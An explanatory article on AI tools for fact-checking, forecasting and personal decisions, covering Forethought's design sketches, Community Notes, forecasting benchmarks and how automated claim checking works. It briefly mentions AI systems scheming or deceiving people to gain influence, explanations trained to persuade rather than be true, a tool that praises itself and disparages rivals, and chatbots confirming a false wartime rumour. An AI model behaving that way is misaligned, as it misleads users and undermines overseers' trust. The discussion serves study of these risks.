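# AI Tools for Better Judgement: Fact-Checking, Forecasting and Personal Decisions

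## What AI tools for judgement are and where the idea came from

A judgement tool is an AI system designed to help people form accurate beliefs or make decisions they will stand by. Some of these tools check claims on social media, some estimate the probability of future events, and others help people think through personal choices. Most of the designs date from 2024 or later, though some of the ideas are older. People already use general chatbots for much of the same work.

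AI tools for judgement could help one person with three different kinds of question in a day. In the morning she sees a video of a bombing that the poster says happened yesterday in a current war. A claim-checking tool could search for earlier copies of the footage, find that it is two years old, and put a short note with a link under the post. At lunch she wonders whether to fix her mortgage now or wait, which depends on what interest rates do next year. A forecasting tool would first have to operationalise that question, which means giving it a date and a clear rule for settling it. It might ask whether the central bank's main rate on 31 December next year will be at least half a point below today's. It would then gather news and past patterns and return a probability with reasons. In the evening she rereads a job offer that would mean moving to another city. No tool can look up whether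 she should accept, but one could collect facts she lacks, such as rents or the employer's finances, or ask her what she would miss about where she lives now. If she is about to accept late at night, it could also remind her that the email can wait until morning.

### Three families and a few basic concepts

Her three problems illustrate three types of tool. Claim-checking tools examine statements that have already been made and the records of whoever made them. Forecasting tools estimate what will happen or explore what might. Personal decision tools help someone with their own choices by providing information or asking questions.

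Nearly all of these tools run on a language model, an AI system that learns from a very large body of text and then answers questions and carries out tasks in words. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chatbots, products that let people converse with such a model. Computers have long made narrow forecasts, such as of the weather, using data on that subject alone. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, newer AI forecasters work from the news much as people do, but more broadly and quickly, and can explain their reasoning.

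Builders of specialised tools usually wrap the language model in a scaffold, which is software that splits a task into steps, runs searches and combines the results. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that using such a system is much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive because the system does more work. Scaffolds commonly include retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to use as evidence. A model's training text ends at a certain date, so without retrieval it has no information about, say, last week's interest-rate decision.

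Testing whether these tools work requires ground truth, an independent record of the right answers to score them against. Forecasting has the best supply, because outcomes become known with time. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. To count, the rocket had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April. The question resolved "yes" on 20 April without any need for debate.

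Claim checking has ground truth for some claims, such as whether a video predates a war, but much less for claims on which informed people disagree. For these, the research organisation Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) tentatively suggests letting users name the sources they trust, or openly marking the topic as controversial. Both options are workable, but neither settles who is right. Personal decisions are harder still to assess, since someone who turns down a job will never see how it would have gone. The usual substitute for ground truth here is the endorsed decision, one that the person still approves of after reflection.

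The basic test for a tool that gives probabilities is calibration, which means that events it calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. But if half the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated without giving any indication of which events will happen. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster reports *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so the score rewards honest forecasts over ones shaded up or down.

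### The choices every builder faces

A builder has to decide early whether the tool will run only on request or also flag things unprompted. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), on personal decisions, calls the first kind angels in the pocket and the second angels on the shoulder. The argument for the second kind is that people rarely think to check the claims that fool them. The drawbacks are cost and false alarms, which make an always-on tool annoying. Forethought estimated the cost of a tool that flags manipulative wording as someone reads. An hour's reading is about 600 sentences. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per call, that takes 3 million tokens, which would cost at least a dollar and perhaps tens or hundreds, depending on the model. Forethought thinks five calls per sentence is probably excessive, and prices fall, but in late 2025 it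 was too expensive to check everything for everyone.

A tool costs less per person when it serves the public instead of one reader. Forethought roughly estimates that an AI-written note on a single post costs between one and ten cents, which is a lot for one person but trivial when split among thousands. However, a public tool has to satisfy people who disagree with each other, and it cannot adapt to anyone's circumstances. It can estimate the chance of a rate cut for all borrowers, but it cannot tell a particular borrower whether to fix her mortgage rate, because that depends on her savings, which she is unlikely to want to publish.

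A tool may give the user a verdict, some evidence or a question. The team behind Birdwatch, Twitter's system of user-written notes on posts, took a long time to decide which to give. *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, describes the original design as an orange box headed "This is misleading information". The team ended with a calmer box and a line explaining that readers had added context, and they avoid the phrase "fact check", because they want people to draw their own conclusions. Readers have to do more work with evidence than with a verdict, though, and a forecaster can hardly avoid giving a verdict, since its purpose is to produce a probability. Questions suit cases like the job offer, where the user already knows many of the relevant facts.

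The tools also differ in who makes the final decision. On Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, the users who rate notes do. Baxter and colleagues designed it so that the company can't promote or demote individual notes. Unless a bad note breaks platform rules, their remedy is to fix the system that produced it. A recommender system is at the other extreme, because it selects content before people see it. Forethought wants its personal tools to leave real choices to the user, and calls similar tools that constrain or manipulate people "fallen angels". The boundary can be unclear, since Forethought's own sketch of a tool that warns people before they do something regrettable includes an option to alert a trusted outsider.

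Finally, the tool can be a separate product or part of something people already use. Birdwatch began on its own site, which kept the audience small while the team learned what people would write. But a small audience is a drawback for a mature tool. Forethought points out that claim-checking tools do the most good when they reach many people, and that most people will not look for them. This is a reason to build them into social networks and browsers, although a company that depends on advertising may resist a tool that moves attention elsewhere. Another option is to supply them to experts and other software, which can help people who never use the tools themselves, just as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data. In *Design sketches* (2026), on tools for strategic awareness, Forethought expects the main users of forecasting tools to be governments,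 companies and other organisations.

### Thirteen sketches

Forethought published designs for thirteen technologies between December 2025 and February 2026. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) lists them in clusters that match the three families fairly well.

| Family | Sketch | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | Community notes for everything | Put context that a broad range of readers find helpful beside misleading content anywhere online |
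| Claim checking | Rhetoric highlighting | Flag sentences that persuade but mislead, or that misrepresent the work they cite |
| Claim checking | Reliability tracking | Show how well a person's or organisation's past statements on a topic have held up |
| Claim checking | Epistemic virtue evals | Test and compare AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation |
| Claim checking | Provenance tracing | Follow a claim back through its citations to the original evidence |
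| Forecasting | Ambient superforecasting | Answer a plain question about the future at the level of the best human forecasters, as easily as a web search |
| Forecasting | Scenario planning on tap | Simulate a situation many times and pick out what drives the different outcomes |
| Forecasting | Automated OSINT (open-source intelligence) | Analyse mainly public information to work out what organisations and people are doing, and why |
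| Personal decisions | Aligned recommender systems | Choose content that users will still be glad of weeks later |
| Personal decisions | Personalised learning systems | Build a course around one person's goals, habits and gaps in knowledge |
| Personal decisions | Deep briefing | Compile the facts, options and trade-offs for a decision |
| Personal decisions | Reflection scaffolding | Coach someone through a tricky situation, mostly by asking questions |
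| Personal decisions | Guardian angels | Run in the background and warn users who are about to do something they may regret |

Some of the tools fit only loosely. Automated OSINT is about the present, and the evals test other AI systems. A recommender or a tutor shapes what someone knows more than it shapes any one decision. Forethought also lists tools for negotiation, group coordination and confidential verification, which fall outside the thirteen. It presents all of these tools as early sketches. It considers basic versions of most of them feasible, but this is a judgement about the technology and is not yet based on experience with users. Community notes are the exception, because a predecessor already works.

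### From Birdwatch to the sketches

That ancestor dates from the end of 2019, when Baxter and colleagues were looking for an alternative to in-house moderators and professional fact-checkers. Both were slow and could cover only a small share of posts, and many users did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. Twitter launched Birdwatch in the last week of January 2021 (Mukhopadhyay, 2021, *Twitter launches new feature to tackle misinformation*), with 500 participants on the first day. A note counted as valid if 84% of its raters found it helpful, and notes did not appear on posts. During the pilot, the team replaced this supermajority rule with a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours content that people who usually disagree can agree on. Birdwatch opened to the whole United States in October 2022 and to the world that December. People wrote all the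 notes until 2025, when the first notes by bots appeared on X, as Twitter was by then called.

Language-model forecasters were much less useful at first. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments and a news archive sorted by date, so that a model could be limited to what people knew at the time. The best model answered 65% of yes/no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human crowd. Two years later, Halawi and colleagues tested 14 newer models and found that most were no better than chance, or barely better, when they had to answer from memory. The best had a Brier score of 0.208, where lower is better. With retrieval and a scaffold, their system reached 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's gave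 0.146, so the system improved the crowd's forecasts even though it was less accurate on its own. By summer 2026 the gap had nearly closed. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots.

The idea that such tools form a field that people should work on deliberately is more recent. Lukas Finnveden set it out in August 2024 in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* Epistemics here means how people and societies come to know things. Finnveden divided the work into making AI better at finding the truth relative to its other abilities, and getting people to trust what AI finds neither too much nor too little. His list of earlier writing included both research on AI forecasting and warnings about AI persuasion.

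In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation funded people to build such tools through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*. The fellowship ran for twelve weeks, from 14 July to 3 October, and offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The organisers described it as a cross between a research fellowship and a start-up incubator, and wanted prototypes that would help people make sense of complex situations and act together. Squishy Computer's *Deep Future* introduces one project the programme supported, an agent for scenario planning. Its builder says it can do a multi-day strategic analysis in 15 minutes, but how good the analysis is remains unclear. The Forethought sketches began to appear that December, and their acknowledgements include Finnveden.

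### The chatbots people already have

The woman with the job offer would probably ask a chatbot rather than look for a special tool. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's search-like queries came to about a fifth of Google's volume, with a large share about finance and health. Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant each have a billion or more monthly users, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*.

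Much of this traffic is already help with judgement. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80%. They attribute ChatGPT's economic value to decision support. For personal choices, the closest count is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In about 6% of a random sample of a million conversations, users wanted advice on what they themselves should do, and 26% of those concerned work and careers, including whether to take a job. These shares are approximate because an automated classifier did the sorting and Claude's users are not typical of the public. They also don't show whether the answers are good.

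A dedicated tool therefore has to be better than the chatbot its users already have open. Forethought suggests several ways it might be. Its interface could suit the task better than a chat window, or its builder could train the model on the working methods of coaches and analysts. The tool could gather context that users would struggle to put into words. Its makers could also judge it by what people later think of their decisions, instead of by how pleased they are in the moment. Forethought also considers the possibility that a dedicated tool has no advantage, in which case it makes sense to press the chatbot companies to do this work well.

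## The case for building the tools before advanced AI is in general use

A general chatbot may do next year what a specialised judgement tool does today, so it is fair to ask why anyone should hurry. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave an answer in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Their concern is existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Finnveden's essay of the year before supplies most of the reasons for thinking that early choices last. Together they give an argument with four premises:

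1. Better judgement prevents some catastrophes that people could have avoided.
2. People can change when particular AI applications arrive, even if they cannot change the pace of AI as a whole.
3. While AI is advancing fast, a small change can put a protective capability ahead of the danger it guards against.
4. Early choices about which tools to build and trust tend to persist.

The conclusion is that some people should build and spread judgement tools before advanced AI is in general use, meaning before AI far stronger than today's is at work throughout business and government. The argument still holds if one of its last two premises is false. If a short lead at the right moment prevents a disaster, it hardly matters whether early choices persist, and if they do persist, the exact order of arrival matters less. The argument fails, however, without the claims that some catastrophes can be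 prevented and that arrival dates can be moved.

### Mistakes that nobody wanted

80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, part of a careers guide, opens with a list of institutional failures: decades of ignoring climate scientists, a poor response to early warnings about COVID-19, and wars that every side later regretted. The climate example is weak here because governments already had the warnings, and a forecasting tool would only have given them another. Vaintrob gives a better example in a recorded conversation about her paper. Early in the pandemic, people overlooked ventilation, so schools kept their windows closed. Nobody gained from that, so better advice might have been enough to change it.

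In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden argues that most of the danger from AI comes from "unforced errors". Very few powerful people want AI to seize control or humanity to die out, so if either happens, it will mostly be because people underestimated the risk. He says his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about that risk.

That is one person's estimate, and it assumes that people who see a danger can act on it. A company may understand the risk and still carry on because its rival will. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want tools for negotiating agreements and verifying treaties as well as for forecasting and fact-checking. Judgement tools on their own help most when people share interests but are unsure of the facts.

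### Moving the dates

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't think anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable things soon after they become possible. The possible speed-up may be only weeks or a few months for the most obviously profitable applications, but many months or even years for those that are hard to imagine in advance or that nobody has much incentive to build.

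Useful tools can be built sooner because a model can often do a task long before anyone can use a product that does it. Vaintrob puts this delay at months, at least. In that time someone has to collect examples of good work, write the scaffold, design an interface and win over the first users. An outsider with money or skill can speed up each step. For example, a funder might pay for a dataset of past decisions with known errors, to train a tool that catches similar ones. Vaintrob recalls a paper from around late 2023 by the research group Epoch, which found that this kind of work, such as extra training on a task, better prompts and scaffolds, could improve a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in its original training.

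Developing a tool a few months sooner could mean that it arrives before the threat it counters. Suppose, hypothetically, that 18 months from now AI becomes widely available that can easily fabricate a whole body of consistent evidence, including documents, photographs and witness statements. Without special effort, a tool that traces any claim to its origin comes into use in month 22, which gives forgers four months with little to stop them. If extra funding brings the tool forward by six months, readers have it in month 16, two months before the forgeries begin.

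The same six months would help much less if the gap were three years, since the tool would still arrive 30 months late. Nobody knows the gap in advance. If the tool's delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to 24 months, a six-month speed-up makes the tool arrive first in one case out of four and shortens the unprotected period in the others. The date when people start using the tool also matters. If it is ready in month 16 but takes five months to reach newsrooms, it is three months late.

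Forgers and checkers may well rely on the same new model. In that case, who gets ahead depends almost entirely on who builds an application around it first, which is the part outsiders can influence. Vaintrob adds that each month matters more as progress speeds up, because the tools then improve more in a month.

### An older idea and its difficulties

The idea of steering the order in which technologies arrive is much older than AI. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes an early case from China's Warring States period, when the followers of Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make attacks impractical. Nick Bostrom named the idea differential technological development in 2002. His definition, quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those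 that reduce the hazards of other technologies. A later academic version by Sandberg, Dafoe and others, quoted in *Beyond Defensive Technology*, adds low-risk substitutes for risky technologies. Vitalik Buterin's "def/acc", short for defensive acceleration, is a similar idea.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) presents the plan for AI tools as a specialised form of this idea that covers only AI and concentrates on speeding up good applications. One reason for this focus is that anyone can build a useful tool without permission, whereas a delay fails if a single capable developer refuses to join. Another is that few people object to a better fact-checker, while slowing down other people's work turns them into opponents.

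Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban that doesn't stop everyone can still be worth having, just as house locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen's main complaint is that people often disagree about which technologies are protective. For example, many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looked defensive, would make the United States more likely to strike first, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Nielsen suspects few people today would put work on superintelligence on such a list.

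Some judgement tools could also be used for good or harm. Automated OSINT, the analysis of mainly public information, could help a journalist expose a secret weapons programme, but it could also help a secret police force find the journalist's sources. Tools that trace quotations and citations are easier to classify because it is hard to think of much harm they would do.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a different reason for pessimism about defensive acceleration. Under light regulation, defences would have to work in every area where AI could help someone cause mass destruction. The paper also says that the approach might avoid some risks. The case for building judgement tools early is likewise only that they might avoid some risks, which makes them a poor substitute for regulation.

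### Why early choices might last

Finnveden considers his case for persistence less solid than his case that good judgement matters. One reason he gives for persistence is that good and bad methods both reinforce themselves. People often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but they already need some judgement to recognise which methods lead to it. A ministry that scores its advisers' forecasts learns whom to listen to, while one that doesn't may promote whoever sounds most confident, and that person has little reason to start keeping scores.

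Forethought later added historical examples in an essay on the good and bad effects of AI on how people form beliefs. In the Scientific Revolution, good methods led to better ones. Cults, by contrast, often protect bad methods by requiring members to cut off friends and relatives who question the group. AI may strengthen both tendencies, because its output becomes training data for later models and because the first systems people use shape what they expect and will pay for.

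His other main argument is that people accept a method more readily before they know whom it will contradict. Anyone who sincerely believes something expects an accurate method to confirm it. A year before an election, two rival parties might therefore both agree to let an AI system check the costings in their manifestos. If it then found a large funding gap in one manifesto, that party would have a reason to oppose it. The drawback is that agreement is easiest before the tool has a record, when nobody can tell whether it deserves agreement.

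Other forces pull public understanding back from the extremes. Sustained deception takes a lot of labour and willing helpers, and people become more careful when they notice they are being fooled. Forethought expects AI to weaken both checks, because automated labour is cheap and doesn't depend on finding willing people, and because AI changes people's surroundings faster than they can adapt. It therefore thinks it fairly likely that public understanding will become much better or much worse than it has ever been. This argument rests on a few historical patterns, and there has been little time to see whether AI follows them.

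### Honesty as an equilibrium

Tools that expose false claims could also change how many people make them. Forethought describes two states in which a society can settle, much as countries settle into high or low corruption. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest, so people think it worth investigating a suspected lie and disapprove of the liar. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying seems normal and few people punish it, so liars often benefit.

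A simple model shows how both states can be stable. Suppose a lie brings the speaker a gain *G*, and exposure, which has probability *p*, brings a penalty *L*. Lying is worthwhile when *G* > *pL*. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. If rivals and journalists expose 40% of lies, the expected penalty is 16 and speakers do better to be honest, but if they expose only 10%, the expected penalty is 4 and speakers do better to lie. Each state sustains itself because checkers can examine every lie closely when there are few but are overwhelmed when there are thousands. A tool that raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 30% would raise the expected penalty to 12, more than the gain from lying, and as lies became rarer, the remaining ones would be easier to catch.

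False flags weaken the incentive to be honest. If the tool also wrongly flags 10% of honest statements, and the audience cannot tell these flags from correct ones, honest speakers lose 4 on average too. The extra loss from lying falls to 40 × (*p* − 0.10), so the chance of exposure has to reach 35% before honesty is the better choice.

The weakest point of the model is the penalty, because exposure deters lying only if the audience cares. If only half the audience cares, the penalty falls to 20 and the threshold rises to 50%. If fewer than a quarter do, the penalty is below 10, and lying pays even when exposure is certain. Forethought says that politicians make impossible promises because they know voters won't remember them. A tool that tracks promises could solve that, but it wouldn't change voters who remember and don't mind. A commenter on Forethought's later essay suspects that most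 of the work is getting people to want an accurate picture. When people feel threatened, they look to a group for security, and much of what they then say and believe serves to hold the group together.

Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack the tools that rate them, and perhaps to launch rival tools. It suggests starting with users who have a strong need for accuracy, such as finance companies that trade on what firms say about themselves and lose money when they believe a false statement. The idea that these tools could make politics more honest is much more speculative.

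### When AI does the building

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* revises the argument for a world in which AI systems do much of the research and programming. Model quality used to be the main obstacle to building good tools for judgement. Many useful tools could now run on existing models, and the main obstacle is that few people have worked on building them. That obstacle should shrink as AI takes over design, engineering and testing, at least for anyone who can pay for enough computing power.

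Forethought expects three other things to become scarce. One is computing power, and a shortage would give an advantage to AI companies, governments and the richest funders. Another is trust, since even an excellent tool doesn't help people who ignore it. The third is ground truth, because automated researchers can only improve a tool if they have some way to tell what counts as better. Human judgement can serve this purpose, but it becomes relatively more expensive as everything else gets cheaper.

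How much each of these matters depends on the task. A good forecasting tool can build a record that anyone can inspect, because ground truth is plentiful. A tool that rules on misinformation depends much more on trust. Philosophy and other conceptual work have the least ground truth. If developers train a system to produce explanations that people find helpful, they may get merely persuasive ones, and neither they nor the users may notice. Forethought calls this epistemic misalignment. In the discussion under *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a commenter objected that the proposed measures would still leave a risk of catastrophic philosophical error and that readers should be told this plainly. A co-author agreed that the measures guarantee nothing and added that slower AI development would probably help too.

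If this picture is right, building the software early is somewhat less urgent. AI agents may one day write a forecasting tool in an afternoon, but it will still take a year to check forecasts made a year ahead. Forethought recommends starting now on work that happens at human speed, such as gathering people's judgements about what wise decisions look like, or recording how researchers talk through a problem.

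Finnveden also thinks that experiments on which AI arguments lead people to correct forecasts, and which mislead them, may need to start soon. Developers could test a model on past events by training it only on text written before they happened. People can't forget the outcomes they already know, so experiments with them have to run in real time.

### Would the tools come anyway?

One objection is that stronger models will make today's work obsolete. Deep learning did this to earlier translation software, and Vaintrob accepts that a new general model could wipe out a specialised forecaster's lead. She replies that a temporary lead can still be valuable if a crisis happens while it lasts. The lead can also compound, since a forecasting tool that comes into use a year earlier has an extra year to collect useful data.

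Finnveden considers the risk of obsolescence when choosing what to build. He recommends methods that improve as computing power grows, such as having AI systems write large numbers of forecasting questions and resolve them later. He advises against work that companies have strong reasons to do anyway, such as making AI better at long tasks. Even short-lived projects give people useful skills, and a demonstration can persuade governments and AI companies to invest. By these standards, a good test or dataset is more worth building than a scaffold tuned to one model.

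The market may supply the tools anyway. Zershaaneh's *AI for societal decision making* lists this as a possible pitfall of working in the area. Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and that people who care about the results can choose to work on tools with weak demand.

The reply works better for some tools than for others. Investors already want good forecasts, and Forethought itself thinks there is probably enough interest in funding them. Far fewer customers would pay for a public record of politicians' broken promises, although the whole electorate might benefit from one.

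Even supporters disagree about how many people should do this work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested in 2025 that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should make AI applications a focus straight away, though their figure also covers automated safety research and other tools. 80,000 Hours suggests a few hundred people, because the area is immature, the most useful work is uncertain and some of it could do harm.

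### Who else would benefit

A tool that helps people understand the world also helps those who want to deceive them. For example, a model that predicts which notes readers across the political spectrum will find helpful could let a propagandist test false notes before publishing them. Forethought also worries that whoever has the best tools could turn better information into money or political influence, buy better tools and stay ahead. Powerful people and institutions have often tried to distort what others believe. Forethought cites the propaganda of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, the tobacco lobby, and CIA operations to spread confusion. Such campaigns used to need many willing people, but with AI they may need mostly computing power.

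The AI system could also be the deceiver. If it has its own aims and advises people on matters they cannot check, it can mislead them in ways that increase its influence.

The replies are about which tools to build and who gets them. Finnveden proposes measuring how good an AI system is at persuading people of true things compared with persuading them of anything at all, and favouring work that widens the difference. He also wants developers to bring out knowledge that a model has but does not report, since a scheming system would exploit this hidden knowledge. He would like AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time so that they can check one another.

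Provenance tracing does well by these standards because a claim's origin is hard to fake. Forecasting does less well, since an accurate forecast of public opinion is as useful to a disinformation unit as to a health ministry. Building the tools early does not ensure equal access to them, and the growing importance of compute makes equal access less likely.

### Whether better judgement means faster AI

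Some people think anything that brings advanced AI closer makes it harder to handle well. Forethought replies that many tools, such as those for negotiation, have little to do with core AI research. Building them might speed up AI slightly by attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away. A tool that does speed up AI is worth building early only if the benefit of having it sooner outweighs what people would have done with the lost time.

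A reader of *AI for AI for Epistemics*, crediting Steve Byrnes with the point, doubts that judgement can be separated so easily from other abilities. Much of research consists of identifying the problem, sorting out existing knowledge and drawing the right inferences. An AI system that gets better at this becomes both a better adviser and a better AI researcher, though the reader doubts that it improves as much at research as at advising.

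*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* argues the opposite, that honest and capable AI advisers might recognise the danger of letting AI improve itself without control and warn people in time for them to coordinate. The essay admits that developers have a reason to train such warnings out of their models. In the comments, Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, asked whether good judgement in fields with little data is possible without a general increase in capability. The author pointed to curated examples of good reasoning and to elaborate scaffolds. Scaffolds seem safer because they get more out of a model without changing it.

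The rival approach is to slow AI down. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that can change from harmful to safe as people find remedies, though this may happen more slowly as its use grows. A slower roll-out gives people time to learn about the risks and reduce them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concedes that a coordinated delay of all risky technologies may not be achievable, but suggests that even one extra year before superintelligence might be worth having. Both papers give a reason to count it against a tool if it brings stronger AI closer, but neither is an argument against judgement tools in general, which could be among the remedies.

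*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a model in which faster science favours defence. Large organisations have the latest capabilities, and small ones, which pose the threat, lag *T* years behind. If science grows at rate *g* a year, the ratio of safe to offensive capabilities is proportional to (1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup>. If AI gave small organisations a fraction *x* of the capabilities they lack, the ratio would become proportional to 1 / [*x* + (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup>]. If capabilities double over the lag, the defenders' advantage is a factor of 2 when *x* is zero and about 1.33 when *x* is a half, and it disappears when *x* is 1.

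The more doubtful assumption for judgement tools is that the large organisations are the defenders. When the danger is propaganda or surveillance, the attacker may be a government with more computing power than anyone else, and faster progress could widen its lead.

### Misplaced trust, and whether it is already too late

If early choices persist, an early tool could keep its users' trust whether or not it deserves it, which Forethought calls trust lock-in. Someone with an agenda could build a tool that looks neutral but steers its users. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool reaches users first, becomes familiar, and then praises itself and disparages its competitors for commercial reasons.

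Forethought answers that some tool will always come first, so building early does not obviously make a bad outcome more likely. It might even be worse if the people who worry about lock-in let others build the first tool. This argument is persuasive for a product that several companies are about to launch. It is much less persuasive for a tool that nobody else plans to build, because waiting could mean that the first version runs on a better model and has passed better tests. But the reply to the market objection is strongest for those neglected tools. A builder can hardly claim both that others would soon have launched something worse and that nobody else would have built the same tool for years.

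Forethought also recommends making tools open to inspection, so that people can settle disputes about them by checking how they work and how they have behaved. Groups with good motives and little money could focus on publicly testing other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own.

Another objection is that the early period has already ended. Chatbots are very widely used, so if first impressions last, many people have formed theirs. A commenter on *AI for Epistemics* argues that AI is already speeding up fields with quick feedback, such as mathematics, programming and the manipulation of people, but helps little with philosophy, long-term strategy or even economics. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* attributes a similar view to Wei Dai. It still favours speeding up tools for better judgement, because a very rapid advance in AI may bring problems faster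 than institutions can handle them.

The recent tie between bots and professional forecasters suggests that the gap is closing on questions that are settled within months, but it is weak evidence about questions that take decades. AI far stronger than today's is not yet in use throughout business and government, so there is still something to prepare for. The wide use of today's chatbots does change where the effort should go. Vaintrob would like a benchmark that measures how much better informed people are after using an AI tool, so that companies compete to improve the chatbots people already have.

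## How an AI system checks a claim

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, people on X claimed that the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showed China sending cargo planes with military aid to Iran. The claim was false, but X's chatbot, Grok, and the AI account of the search company Perplexity both confirmed it on X. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six of them repeated it as fact.

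Automated checking usually has five steps: picking out the checkable claims, finding evidence, comparing the two, giving a verdict and writing an explanation. A chatbot may do all five within one answer, while a purpose-built system keeps them separate so that its builders can inspect each one. Nobody outside the companies knows which step failed in the case of the planes, but the rumour illustrates what each one involves.

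### Picking out the claims

The rumour contains at least three claims: Chinese cargo planes flew to Iran, they carried military aid, and Flightradar24's data shows this. These claims need different evidence, because a flight tracker records where an aircraft went but not what it carried. A checker that treats the rumour as one claim could find a real flight record and rate all of it as true.

Posts also leave out context. Nobody can check "they sent three more last night" without working out who "they" are and which night it was. In *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) note that many test sets contain claims with such gaps. They rewrote the claims in their own test set so that each makes sense on its own, which is fairer to the systems but removes a difficulty found in real posts.

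A checker also has to separate factual claims from opinions, and models can be too cautious about treating a claim as checkable. In *RAVE* (2025), GPT-4o tended to label political claims as unverifiable when they named few people, places or organisations. Nearly all the claims it selected were checkable, but it missed many others. Adding information about source credibility reduced the problem. Later steps can't recover a missed claim, and the reader gets no sign that the system skipped it.

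### Finding evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, built a checker that searches in two ways. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. Dense retrieval turns texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, so it can match "aircraft" with "plane". The system merges the two rankings by giving each passage 1/(60 + *r*) points for rank *r* in each list, counting from zero. A passage at rank 10 in both lists gets 2/70, or about 0.029, which is higher than the 1/60, or about 0.017, for a passage that tops one list but is missing from the other. Another model reorders the results, and at most eight passages go on to the next step.

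Some claims need a chain of evidence. To check that the founder of Acme was born in France, a system may have to learn that Mira founded Acme, that she was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France. The passage that places Alder in France has almost no words in common with the claim, so many builders let the model search again after reading the first results.

Pavlíček and colleagues compared single and repeated searches on 293 claims. In small collections of evidence that people had selected, a single search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. With the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and repeated searching did not recover the loss. The researchers tested one fairly small model, so a stronger one might search better.

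Retrieval is also the main weakness of chatbots on the live web. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) sorted 1,497 wrong answers to questions about the day's news by cause. In 39%, the chatbot found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in another 33% it answered from a related source with different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but one chatbot instead found an English-language page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always took the right answer from it.

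Many websites block automated readers, and scraping software sometimes captures a cookie notice instead of the article. In the competition that Cao and colleagues ran, one team used a better scraper and got 24% more text about the wording of the claims. New rumours are also hard to check because, for the first few hours, most pages that mention them may only repeat them, and anyone who wants a falsehood to pass can publish more copies.

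### Comparing the evidence and giving a verdict

The model next decides whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. AVeriTeC, a widely used test of claim checking, allows four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). A flight record alone would justify only "not enough evidence" for the claim about military aid.

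Cherry-picking is hard to catch because every number in a post may be right. The Quint describes a post that used a survey to compare two Indian states. Grok and Perplexity both answered that it was true. Perplexity gave reasons why a direct comparison might mislead only later, when other users knew enough to ask more detailed questions.

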